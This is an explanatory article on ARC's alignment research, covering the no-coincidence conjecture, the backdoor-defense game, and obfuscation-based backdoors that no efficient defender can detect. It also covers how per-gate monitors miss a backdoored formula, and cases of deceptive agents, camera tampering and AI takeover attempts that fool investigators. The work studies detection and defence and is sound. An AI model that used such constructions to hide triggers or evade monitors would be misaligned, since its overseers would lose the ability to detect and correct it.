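Dunbar and Aaronson propose a conjecture for tanh networks, in which the coincidence is that no input makes all n outputs negative. The conjecture does not work as printed. There are 2ⁿ inputs, each with a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of making every output negative, so about 37 per cent of random networks would have the property. V could not accept all of these and still reject 99 per cent of random networks. The version Aaronson presented in his talk *Theory and AI Alignment* has inputs of 2n bits, which makes the property as rare as P.

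### Reasons for and against the conjecture

ARC relies mainly on Gowers's intuition, supported by a few small cases. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that small circuits chosen at random from those that satisfy P have very obvious structure. ARC also proved a similar statement about graphs. A random graph with three groups of n points, in which points from different groups are joined with probability proportional to 1/√n, typically has on the order of n^1.5 triangles. If a graph has far more, of order n^1.75 or above, there is always short advice that lets a fast verifier distinguish it from a random graph. However, ARC found this result relatively uninteresting because graphs are too simple, and small circuits may be too simple as well.

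Aaronson is sceptical. He thinks that when a network has such an unlikely property, the default may be that it has it for "some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Readers of ARC's post objected that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that most facts about simple programs are true for no further reason. Jacob Hilton replied that the principle does not cover every coincidence. Among a thousand cases, about ten should show a one-in-a-hundred coincidence, and these need no explanation. The principle applies when coincidences occur much more often than chance predicts, and P is so unlikely that chance predicts none.

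This answers the objection about ordinary facts but does not show that every exception has a short explanation. An ARC researcher acknowledged in the comments that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, De Bona (2025) showed that under an extra assumption the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. The stronger version replaces the 99 per cent with any chosen figure below 100 per cent, measured only among circuits that break the rule, though V may become much slower as the figure rises. A figure of 100 per cent would mean NP = coNP, so this result makes him find the conjecture somewhat less believable, and he leans towards thinking it false.

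No proof or counterexample appears to be public, and either would be very hard to find. De Bona notes that a disproof would show that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit satisfies property P by luck. ARC has said that it might change research direction if it learned the conjecture was false. Even if the conjecture is true, V only accepts or rejects a circuit, whereas developers need an estimate of how often an agent fails.

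### Structure that exists but stays hidden

*Obfuscation* rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing its behaviour. The standard formal version, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, requires that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied cryptographic assumptions. If those assumptions hold, some neural networks have structure that no efficient algorithm can find from their weights, because a large enough network can carry out any obfuscated program.

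This does not refute the no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose someone takes a circuit that satisfies P for a well-understood reason and obfuscates it. π could contain the original circuit, the reason, and the random bits the obfuscator used. V would rerun the obfuscator and check that the result matches. The short explanation exists, but someone who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no feasible way to find it.

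The two questions even involve the same objects, reversible circuits. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues have explored whether small random changes that each preserve a reversible circuit's behaviour could obfuscate any circuit. If so, the random reversible circuits in which ARC hopes to recognise structure would also be a good way to hide it.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study backdoors, or hidden triggers, as a model of deceptive alignment. In their game, every function answers 0 or 1, and both players know which class of functions is allowed:

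1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and does not have to find the trigger, which arrives as the input. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and others described backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect from the model alone. However, Aaronson notes that other researchers have since found technical problems with their paper.

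Defence is possible only because the trigger x* is chosen at random after the attacker has chosen f. For example, consider the class of functions that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew x* beforehand, they could choose an f that returns 1 on x* and a backdoored function f* that returns 1 on some other input. f* would then look just like an ordinary member of the class, and the defender could only guess.

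### When defence is possible in principle

With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For functions that return 1 when a number exceeds some threshold, the VC dimension is 1, because no such function can return 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger.

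Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable chance of winning is

1 − (a constant) × (VC dimension) × ε,

or one half if that is higher. Defence is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. A rarer backdoor is easier to detect in this game, because a function that differs from f on so few inputs has to be an odd member of its class.

The defender exploits this oddness by relearning the function. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender takes about 200,000 random inputs, records the given function's outputs, and uses them to predict its output on the suspicious input. A batch this size has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an input on which f* and f differ, so in most batches every output matches f's. The defender repeats this with many batches and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the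 function's actual output. With these numbers the defender wins at least about 98.5 per cent of the time.

### The gap between possible and efficient defence

The prediction method behind this result takes exponential time. If a class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. But for circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence is possible, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist.

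The attacker starts with a function f whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, and obfuscates the program that computes it. After the trigger x* is drawn at random, the attacker makes a *punctured* key, which gives the same answers on every other input but reveals nothing about the right answer on x*. The backdoored program f* uses this key and has the wrong answer for x* written into its code. The attacker obfuscates f* too.

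We can see why f and f* are hard to tell apart by comparing both with a third program, which contains the punctured key and a hard-coded correct answer for x*. This program behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the hard-coded answer, and nobody without the full key can tell which answer is correct. An efficient defender can therefore distinguish f from f* only slightly better than by guessing at random.

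A defender with unlimited computation would almost always win against the same attack, because the backdoor affects only one input in 2ⁿ, while the VC dimension of such circuits grows only polynomially with n. The code contains the evidence of the backdoor, but extracting it takes too long for a defender with limited computation.

### Defences that use the mechanism

Some defences don't require learning the function. A decision tree tests the input's bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. Christiano and colleagues showed that when all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how deep that leaf is.

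Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and f* differs from f on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. If the trigger's leaf has depth a in f and depth b in f*, then at least one input in 2^(a+b) reaches the same two leaves, and f and f* disagree on all of these inputs. So a + b is at least 60, and at least one of the two leaves has depth 30 or more. In the original tree, a random input reaches a leaf that deep at most about one time in a million (1,000 × 2⁻³⁰). The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in f*, and the defender can detect the backdoor by evaluating the tree once.

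They call this a *mechanistic* defence, because it uses how the function computed its answer. It is close to what ARC wants from anomaly detection, but it does not extend easily to other functions. Thomas Read found a counterexample for formulas made of AND and OR gates, where the obvious check is whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. With three bits, his original formula is "x₂ and x₃", and the backdoored one is

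(x₁ or (x₃ and x₂)) and x₂.

The two formulas disagree only on the input 1, 1, 0. In the n-bit version they disagree on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, but each gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor that checked the gates one by one would detect nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula exposes a term that requires the first n − 1 bits to be 1, but the defender has to know which rewriting to use.

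The game also differs from deceptive alignment in that its trigger is chosen at random, whereas a deceptive agent's trigger would arise from its architecture and training data. Christiano and colleagues find defences based on relearning unsatisfying because similar learning would have produced the deception.

### Watching the training run

A defender who had the full key could defeat the attack on circuits by computing the right answer for the given input and comparing it with the program's output. The key is part of the history of how the attacker built f*, but the finished program hides it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an agent's training history might help in the same way. Mike Winer of ARC believes that monitoring training is necessary for probes to remain reliable under adversarial pressure.

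This plan assumes that structure is easier to recognise as it enters the weights than afterwards. An obfuscator starts from a readable program, so anyone watching it work would see that program first. Gradient descent need not start from anything readable, so someone watching training might see only one incomprehensible network turn into a slightly different one. The full record of training determines the final weights, but there may be no efficient algorithm for extracting an explanation from it.

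The record of a training run can also be far longer than the finished weights. Neyman has asked whether a short "digest" of training can always replace the whole record. Aaronson suggested a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large secret primes, and let a very long number x stand for the training record. The "trained model" is the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, for some fixed b. Someone who has x can also compute the remainder when cˣ is divided by N, for any other base c.

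A short digest exists in this case. With N = 33 = 3 × 11 and x = 1,000,003, it is enough to know that x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Any base that shares no factor with 33 leaves the same remainder when divided by 33 whether it is raised to the power 3 or the power x. But calculating 20 requires the factors of N, and no known efficient algorithm for ordinary computers can find them when N is large. An observer with the entire record could still have no feasible way to compress it into this digest. Aaronson presents this as a potential counterexample, since another digest might work, and nothing suggests that ordinary training resembles RSA.

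### Whether training could hide structure

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction. They consider it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense, with weights that are very hard to reverse-engineer. The 432-parameter network that ARC could not explain may be an example, although nobody knows whether its training record would have helped.

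Ordinary training does not directly reward scrambling a network's structure, because a scrambled network gets the same loss as a clear one. This could change if developers train an agent to lower its estimated failure rate, because harmful structure would then survive only where the estimator misses it.

The record can also be incomplete. If an agent learns by imitating another model, or starts from weights that someone else trained, a secret may have entered before the observer began watching. Developers would also need the training history of those earlier models.

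### What remains for someone with only the weights

Anyone who downloads a finished model is in the defender's position in the game, and usually doesn't know which input is the trigger. If the model comes from an untrusted source, cryptography gives a reason to doubt that any inspection of the weights could rule out a backdoor, so failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

Removing a backdoor may be easier than detecting it, and Aaronson points out that even an undetectable backdoor might be removable. In 2022, Goldwasser and her colleagues showed that a defender can remove certain backdoors from some models without identifying them, provided the models are smooth enough. In 2024, she and others found efficient ways to correct a suspect model's answers when the underlying function is nearly linear or nearly polynomial, though large language models are far more complicated than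 this.

The user could also ask the developer for the training record, but a dishonest developer could supply a false one. Repeating the training and comparing the weights would expose this, but only if the run is exactly reproducible and the user can do as much computation as the developer did.

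## From small networks to large agents trained on real data

The trained networks that ARC has explained so far do tasks that a programmer could specify exactly, on inputs generated by a known formula. A large agent learns from text and conversations, acts through tools and people, and may have a trillion weights instead of 32. ARC's most ambitious goal in *Returning to ARC* has three parts: handling real-world data, finding explanations automatically and efficiently, and answering questions that cannot be answered by sampling. Christiano estimates a 10 per cent chance of achieving all three.

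### Facts with no explanation inside the network

The language model GPT-2 usually continues "Barack" with "Obama". David Matolcsi points out that the full reason involves elections and economic conditions, which an explanation of GPT-2 could not include. He calls this kind of pattern an *empirical regularity*. The network learned it because it held in the training data, and an explanation has to take it as given.

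It is hard to decide which patterns in the data need no further explanation. Someone could also count it as such a pattern that a model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, and a deceptive agent would then pass. Matolcsi came to think that ARC's project was most likely to fail on this problem. He recalled that the team often put off its hardest questions until it could deal with empirical regularities, on which it had made little progress.

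In 2025 ARC expected to take even some facts of logic as given. A chess network may contain a weight that makes a queen worth about nine pawns, because positions with an extra queen led to more wins during training. Although the weight seems only to match an average, the rules of chess determine how useful a queen is, so its value has a deeper explanation. If an explanation can leave out that deeper reason, it is hard to say why it can't also take "the model tells the truth" as given.

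### Spending limited capacity on the right facts

ARC's plan at the time was to score how much each fact mattered, rather than sort facts into those that need explaining and those that do not. An algorithm would look for explanations within a budget set as a share of the training compute, starting with whatever was easiest and most important to explain. ARC hoped that the algorithm would cover everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out.

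Matolcsi's main objection is that the algorithm might use up this budget looking for explanations that the model itself lacks. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards, so a score that rewards good explanations might lead the algorithm to rediscover Newton's physics. Such searches could take far more compute than training the model, and the budget might run out before the algorithm reached anything to do with deception.

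Restricting the search to the model's own thinking would not solve this. Matolcsi doubts anyone can separate a model's thinking from its knowledge of the world. Some of that knowledge also matters for safety, such as what a model expects to see when it is time for a coup. A model's psychology may also contain endless puzzles that the model could not explain either. ARC could try to reward only explanations of what the model understands, but Matolcsi suspects this treats the model too much like a person. For a tiny network that finds the second-largest number in a list, he thinks it makes no sense to ask what the network understands.

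A catastrophe detector might help the algorithm choose. If researchers treat the agent and the detector as one network, they only have to explain why this network rarely reports a catastrophe. They can then ignore parts of the agent that don't affect the detector's output. But ARC had no method for working backwards from the detector's output to the relevant parts of the agent.

In the comments, one defender of the plan replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A network has no room to store "apples fall", "pears fall" and every similar fact separately. As gradient descent lowers the loss, it determines which facts the network memorises and which it derives from a general rule. A suitable score for explanations could do the same, so that an explanation takes as given only the facts memorised in training. Deception would not be among these facts, because a deceptive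 model arrives at its good behaviour by reasoning about its situation.

Matolcsi was not persuaded. He accepts that training tends to find simple networks that perform well, but this tendency does not rule out scheming. The search for explanations would have to find scheming reliably, even though finding it does not help explain the model's performance, and ignore countless other facts that are equally irrelevant to performance. He saw no way to design a score that would achieve both.

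### How ARC changed its position

Hilton first replied that ARC could focus on explaining networks in formally defined settings. After discussing it with others, he conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" and that no realistic application could avoid empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The only exception they found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and they did not find it compelling. Hilton still thought that empirical regularities were no harder than the rest of the problem and would be easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation. But he agreed that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent.

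In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano distinguished more clearly between what ARC wants to explain and what has to be observed. ARC now wants to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as a chess program playing a known opponent. An estimator should be able to derive how much losing a queen lowers the program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. Only facts about an unknown source of inputs have to come from observation.

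Christiano also thinks that researchers no longer have to choose which behaviour the explanation covers. For a network with a trillion parameters, π would have roughly a trillion parameters too, and would help the estimator answer any typical question about the network. A question that takes n bits to specify might need another n bits of advice. π omits details that arose by accident, and the estimator works them out if it has enough compute.

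| Kind of fact | Example | How the method handles it |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern in the outside world | "Obama" follows "Barack" | It learns the pattern from data |
| Structure that training put into the weights | The agent plans several steps ahead | π describes it |
| A consequence of known rules | A queen is worth about nine pawns | The estimator derives it, with help from π |
| An accidental detail | A circuit returns 1 on 49 per cent of 1,024 cases | The estimator checks the cases |

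Christiano proposes learning whatever facts from the data are needed to predict the model's loss, which should include at least everything the model could have learned. He prefers simple facts. The claim "The model M always behaves nicely when asked" is about as complicated as M itself, so he expects that no sensible learning method would adopt it as a fact about the data.

A rough calculation shows how this preference could work. Suppose "Obama" follows "Barack" 10,000 times in the data. Without this fact, each occurrence might take 15 bits to record, or 150,000 bits in total. The fact itself might take only 50 bits to state, so it is clearly worth learning. Now suppose that M behaves well in a million tests, and that the method already gives good behaviour a 99 per cent probability in each one. Recording the results takes about 14,500 bits. If M takes a trillion bits to describe, adding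 the fact "M always behaves well" takes far more bits than it saves.

One weakness of this argument is that the estimator already has M's weights, and anyone who can refer to M can write "M behaves well" in a few words. To exclude that statement, the method has to learn about the data without mentioning M. This rule is natural for web pages written before M existed, but harder to apply when an agent trains on the results of its own actions, because its behaviour is then part of the data. Christiano says this part of the plan has received less attention than the rest, though he feels good about it. ARC could test it fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

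### Explaining a model before it has a task

Developers usually train a language model to predict the next word of existing text before training it to act as an assistant or agent. This first stage, called *pre-training*, may still use most of the compute. ARC's explainer would have to start during pre-training, when the model's ability to predict text is all there is to explain, since there is no plan or action yet.

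ARC proposes to explain why the model gets a low prediction loss, then adapt that explanation as later training gives the model specific tasks. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory. Pre-training produces general abilities that a little more training can turn into many different skills, so an explanation of those abilities might adapt just as easily. But the explanation would have to cover everything the model can do, which he finds very daunting.

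The timing of ARC's method also matters, because by the time it is available, a company may be building its products on a model that it pre-trained years earlier, without anyone looking for structure during the training. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Agents that use tools and work with people

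Let W be the agent's environment, which receives each action and returns what the agent observes next. When an agent edits a file, runs it and reads the error message, the computation alternates between the model M and W, perhaps hundreds of times. The probability of a catastrophe depends on both M and W. Developers have M's weights, but they may have no equivalent description of W, which can include a search engine and several colleagues.

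Matolcsi argues that no analysis of the weights can reveal everything on the internet or everything about human nature. ARC concluded that the explanation should contain as much information about these things as the model does. Mike Winer of ARC hopes to achieve this by adding each fact to the advice as the model learns it. If a model learns that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, the advice would include this too, and the estimator could use it to identify a plan to use the chemical as dangerous even if no person could.

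Matolcsi could not see what such an explanation would explain. If it can use only what the model believes, it seems to explain why the model expects to succeed, but ARC wants to explain why it does succeed. Christiano replied that the aim is to explain actual success. The method would learn facts about the environment, such as "the calculator returns accurate results", in the same flexible form that neural networks use, and train them to predict what happens. It would then take these facts as given and analyse the agent mechanistically.

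The learned model of the environment would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose that at every step, the probability it gives to any set of responses is within δ of the true probability. Over H steps, the estimated chance of a catastrophe can then be wrong by as much as

H · δ.

For an agent that takes 100 steps, guaranteeing an error below 10⁻⁹ requires δ to be below 10⁻¹¹. Nobody can predict people's replies to an email with that precision. But the bound describes the worst case, and most errors in predicting replies will be unrelated to catastrophes. A less accurate model could therefore still expose a dangerous agent during training, but it could not support a claim that the true risk is one in a billion.

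People also explain the behaviour of others by their goals. Matolcsi expects food on the shop's shelves in the morning because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, not because he knows how they do it. An explanation of an agent that hires people will need similar shortcuts. But the shortcut "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" applies equally to an AI that guards the diamond honestly and one that tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi never learned which shortcuts ARC would accept.

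The same problem arises when an agent builds another AI to do its work. Christiano replies that ARC does not promise to make every later system safe. An aligned AI that builds a successor will face the same uncertainty that human developers face now, and ARC can only offer it better methods.

For failures that unfold slowly, Christiano suggests using the estimator to predict how likely it is that something would look badly wrong if people investigated. This probability should rise sharply when an agent begins an attempt to take over. If the agent can fool the investigators, people could instead estimate what they would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most revealing moment. He thinks answering this would solve most of the problem, though it would be far from foolproof. Readers of *Returning to ARC* also asked how the method would detect that short-term actions will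 have disastrous long-term effects, and whether it would work for agents that keep learning after release. ARC has no worked-out method for either.

### Chess as a test between toy tasks and language

A chess program would let researchers study long sequences of actions in an environment whose rules are known exactly. They could start with two random players, which need no neural network. Christiano's first task would be to estimate the probability that White wins from a given position if both sides choose their moves at random, more accurately than by playing out random games. He thinks this is probably very tractable. He expects an algorithm that tracks how features of the position change during the game, and adds interactions between more features when it needs greater accuracy.

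Researchers could then study NNUE, a small neural network that chess programs use to judge positions. They would have to explain from its weights why its judgements match the results of games between random players. Christiano guesses that success would take ARC about halfway to explaining a language model.

Chess would still leave out the outside world, and Matolcsi worries that such tasks avoid the questions that trouble him most. But he would be extremely impressed by a single method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and would then hope that it could extend to real data.

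### The cost of a complete explanation

At two bytes per parameter, an explanation with a trillion parameters would need about two terabytes of storage, roughly as much as the network it explains. Finding the explanation would be more expensive than storing it, and may double the cost of training. ARC calls this doubling an alignment tax of 100 per cent.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute would have to train a smaller model or train it for less time. If leading developers double their training compute every year, a company with this overhead will be about a year behind an equally rich competitor without it. Whether that is acceptable depends on what other companies do and on whether governments require the same of everyone. Developers would need the extra compute mainly during training, because Winer expects them to use the explanation to align the network and then deploy the network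 itself.

A tax of 100 per cent is also only a hope. Nobody knows the true figure, because no explainer yet exists for a trained network of any practical size. Christiano says ARC is prepared to abandon any method whose compute grows faster with model size than training compute does. Researchers could use this rule to eliminate bad ideas early, since they can measure how compute grows on small networks.

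### Complete explanations and partial ones

Most interpretability researchers accept partial explanations. One common tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, breaks a network's internal signals into features, as the crosscoder does. People can often recognise what a feature responds to, but each feature covers only a tiny part of what the network does. In a discussion of ARC's plans, one commenter estimated that human-written explanations of these features recover approximately none of the benefit of the compute spent on training.

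Christiano wants an exhaustive explanation that grows with the model and keeps fine detail. This is the right standard for certification in principle, because a partial explanation may leave out a hidden trigger. Partial explanations are still useful for finding faults, and they already exist for large models.

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months on a work trial at ARC, doubts that a general theory of heuristic arguments is the right foundation for understanding networks. He compares ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple grids of cells that change by fixed rules. Such grids may be worth studying even if they are not the basis of physics, and the same may be true of independence assumptions in networks. Vaintrob wanted ARC to test its ideas on real examples. For instance, he said ARC did not even have a guess about which parts of an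 image network researchers can treat as independent when the network draws the random texture of a cat's fur.

Vaintrob later withdrew part of his criticism after talking to Scott Aaronson. He had thought that ARC was trying to merge logic and statistics for no good reason. A full account of surprising behaviour has to allow for both statistical and logical reasons. For example, a circuit may return 1 unusually often for a statistical reason, such as a final layer made mostly of OR gates, which usually return 1, or for a logical one, such as returning 0 only when it finds a counterexample to a theorem.

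Vaintrob still expects any universal theory to fail on cryptography and on statements that are true but unprovable. He would rather ARC looked for useful results about particular systems, as physicists do. Physicists often simplify a complicated material by averaging over its small-scale detail, and their assumptions hold when the material changes slightly. He argues that a theory of networks can also be robust in this way without covering every possible network.

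Hilton agreed with much of this. He was comfortable defending the search for a mathematical notion of explanation, but was less sure of ARC's particular versions and thought ARC had focused too much on one of them in the past. He defended the mathematical approach partly by arguing that ordinary interpretability had rarely outperformed simpler methods on practical tasks. Vaintrob thought that test was too strict for a young science, and said that by the same standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until farmers used his theory to breed better crops.

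Hilton also thinks that the research could be useful even if the full plan fails. He expects that people would find important uses for a formal framework that worked convincingly on real neural networks, as they would for a complete explanation of a network by ordinary interpretability. Matolcsi agrees that such a framework would be exciting, but doubts that ARC can build one without solving the problem of empirical regularities. He puts the chance that the ambitious plan works at about zero, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent that he recalls his colleagues usually giving. But he thinks there is a decent chance that the work will produce a useful technique.

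### The distance to frontier models

The gap in size is enormous:

| Network | Parameters | What researchers have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network that reads three numbers | 32 | A more or less complete explanation |
| Trained network that reads ten numbers | 432 | A partial explanation, with no good estimate of accuracy |
| Random networks in Phase 2 of ARC's contest | About 17 million | Good estimates, with no learned structure to explain |
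| Largest language models | Trillions, according to Christiano | Neither an explanation nor a mechanistic estimate |

Hilton's team also estimated rare outputs of trained language models with up to four layers, but without explaining how the models work.

A reader of *Returning to ARC* claims to have gone further by calculating the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights. The code is private, so others cannot check the calculation. The reader's summary, written by a language model, gives 0.953019 for both the calculated and sampled accuracy, with a difference of exactly zero. This is a reason to doubt the claim, because a sampled figure contains random error and an independent calculation would be unlikely to match it exactly. The method may only be sorting the errors found in the same samples.

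Going from 32 parameters to a trillion takes about 35 doublings. If the largest network that ARC can explain doubled in size every three months, reaching a trillion parameters would take nearly nine years. But progress may be less steady, because ARC is looking for an automatic method that handles larger networks by using more compute, and such a method might advance from hundreds of parameters to billions very quickly. Success on the 432-parameter network would therefore mean much more if an algorithm found the explanation than if a person did.

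### Whether the work could arrive in time

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (9 September 2026), Christiano wrote that there is a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He noted OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast is very uncertain, ranging from several months to several years. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, reports that Christiano also warned that full automation could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years since the transformer's invention.

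If these forecasts are right, ARC has very little time. To reach a trillion parameters within 18 months, the largest network it can explain would have to double in size about every 16 days. ARC would also need to learn how to handle real data and environments. Winer says that ARC has only recently turned the problem of real data into specific technical questions, and has not yet answered them.

Developers could slow down, or use existing safety methods to keep control of AI for longer. Christiano expects this to gain months or years rather than decades, and thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not. AI could also speed up ARC's research. In August 2026 ARC was recruiting someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible, and a language model had already written the code for one of the better entries in its contest. But Christiano sees reason to do the difficult thinking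 now, because AI systems may remain poor at conceptual research until late in the process, and people may not be able to check the systems' ideas quickly enough to rely on them.

He thinks the work is worth doing even if success is unlikely. He estimates that ARC's research over the next few years could cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. He considers this a good return for a small organisation, though the figure is his own judgement about a project he leads. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027.
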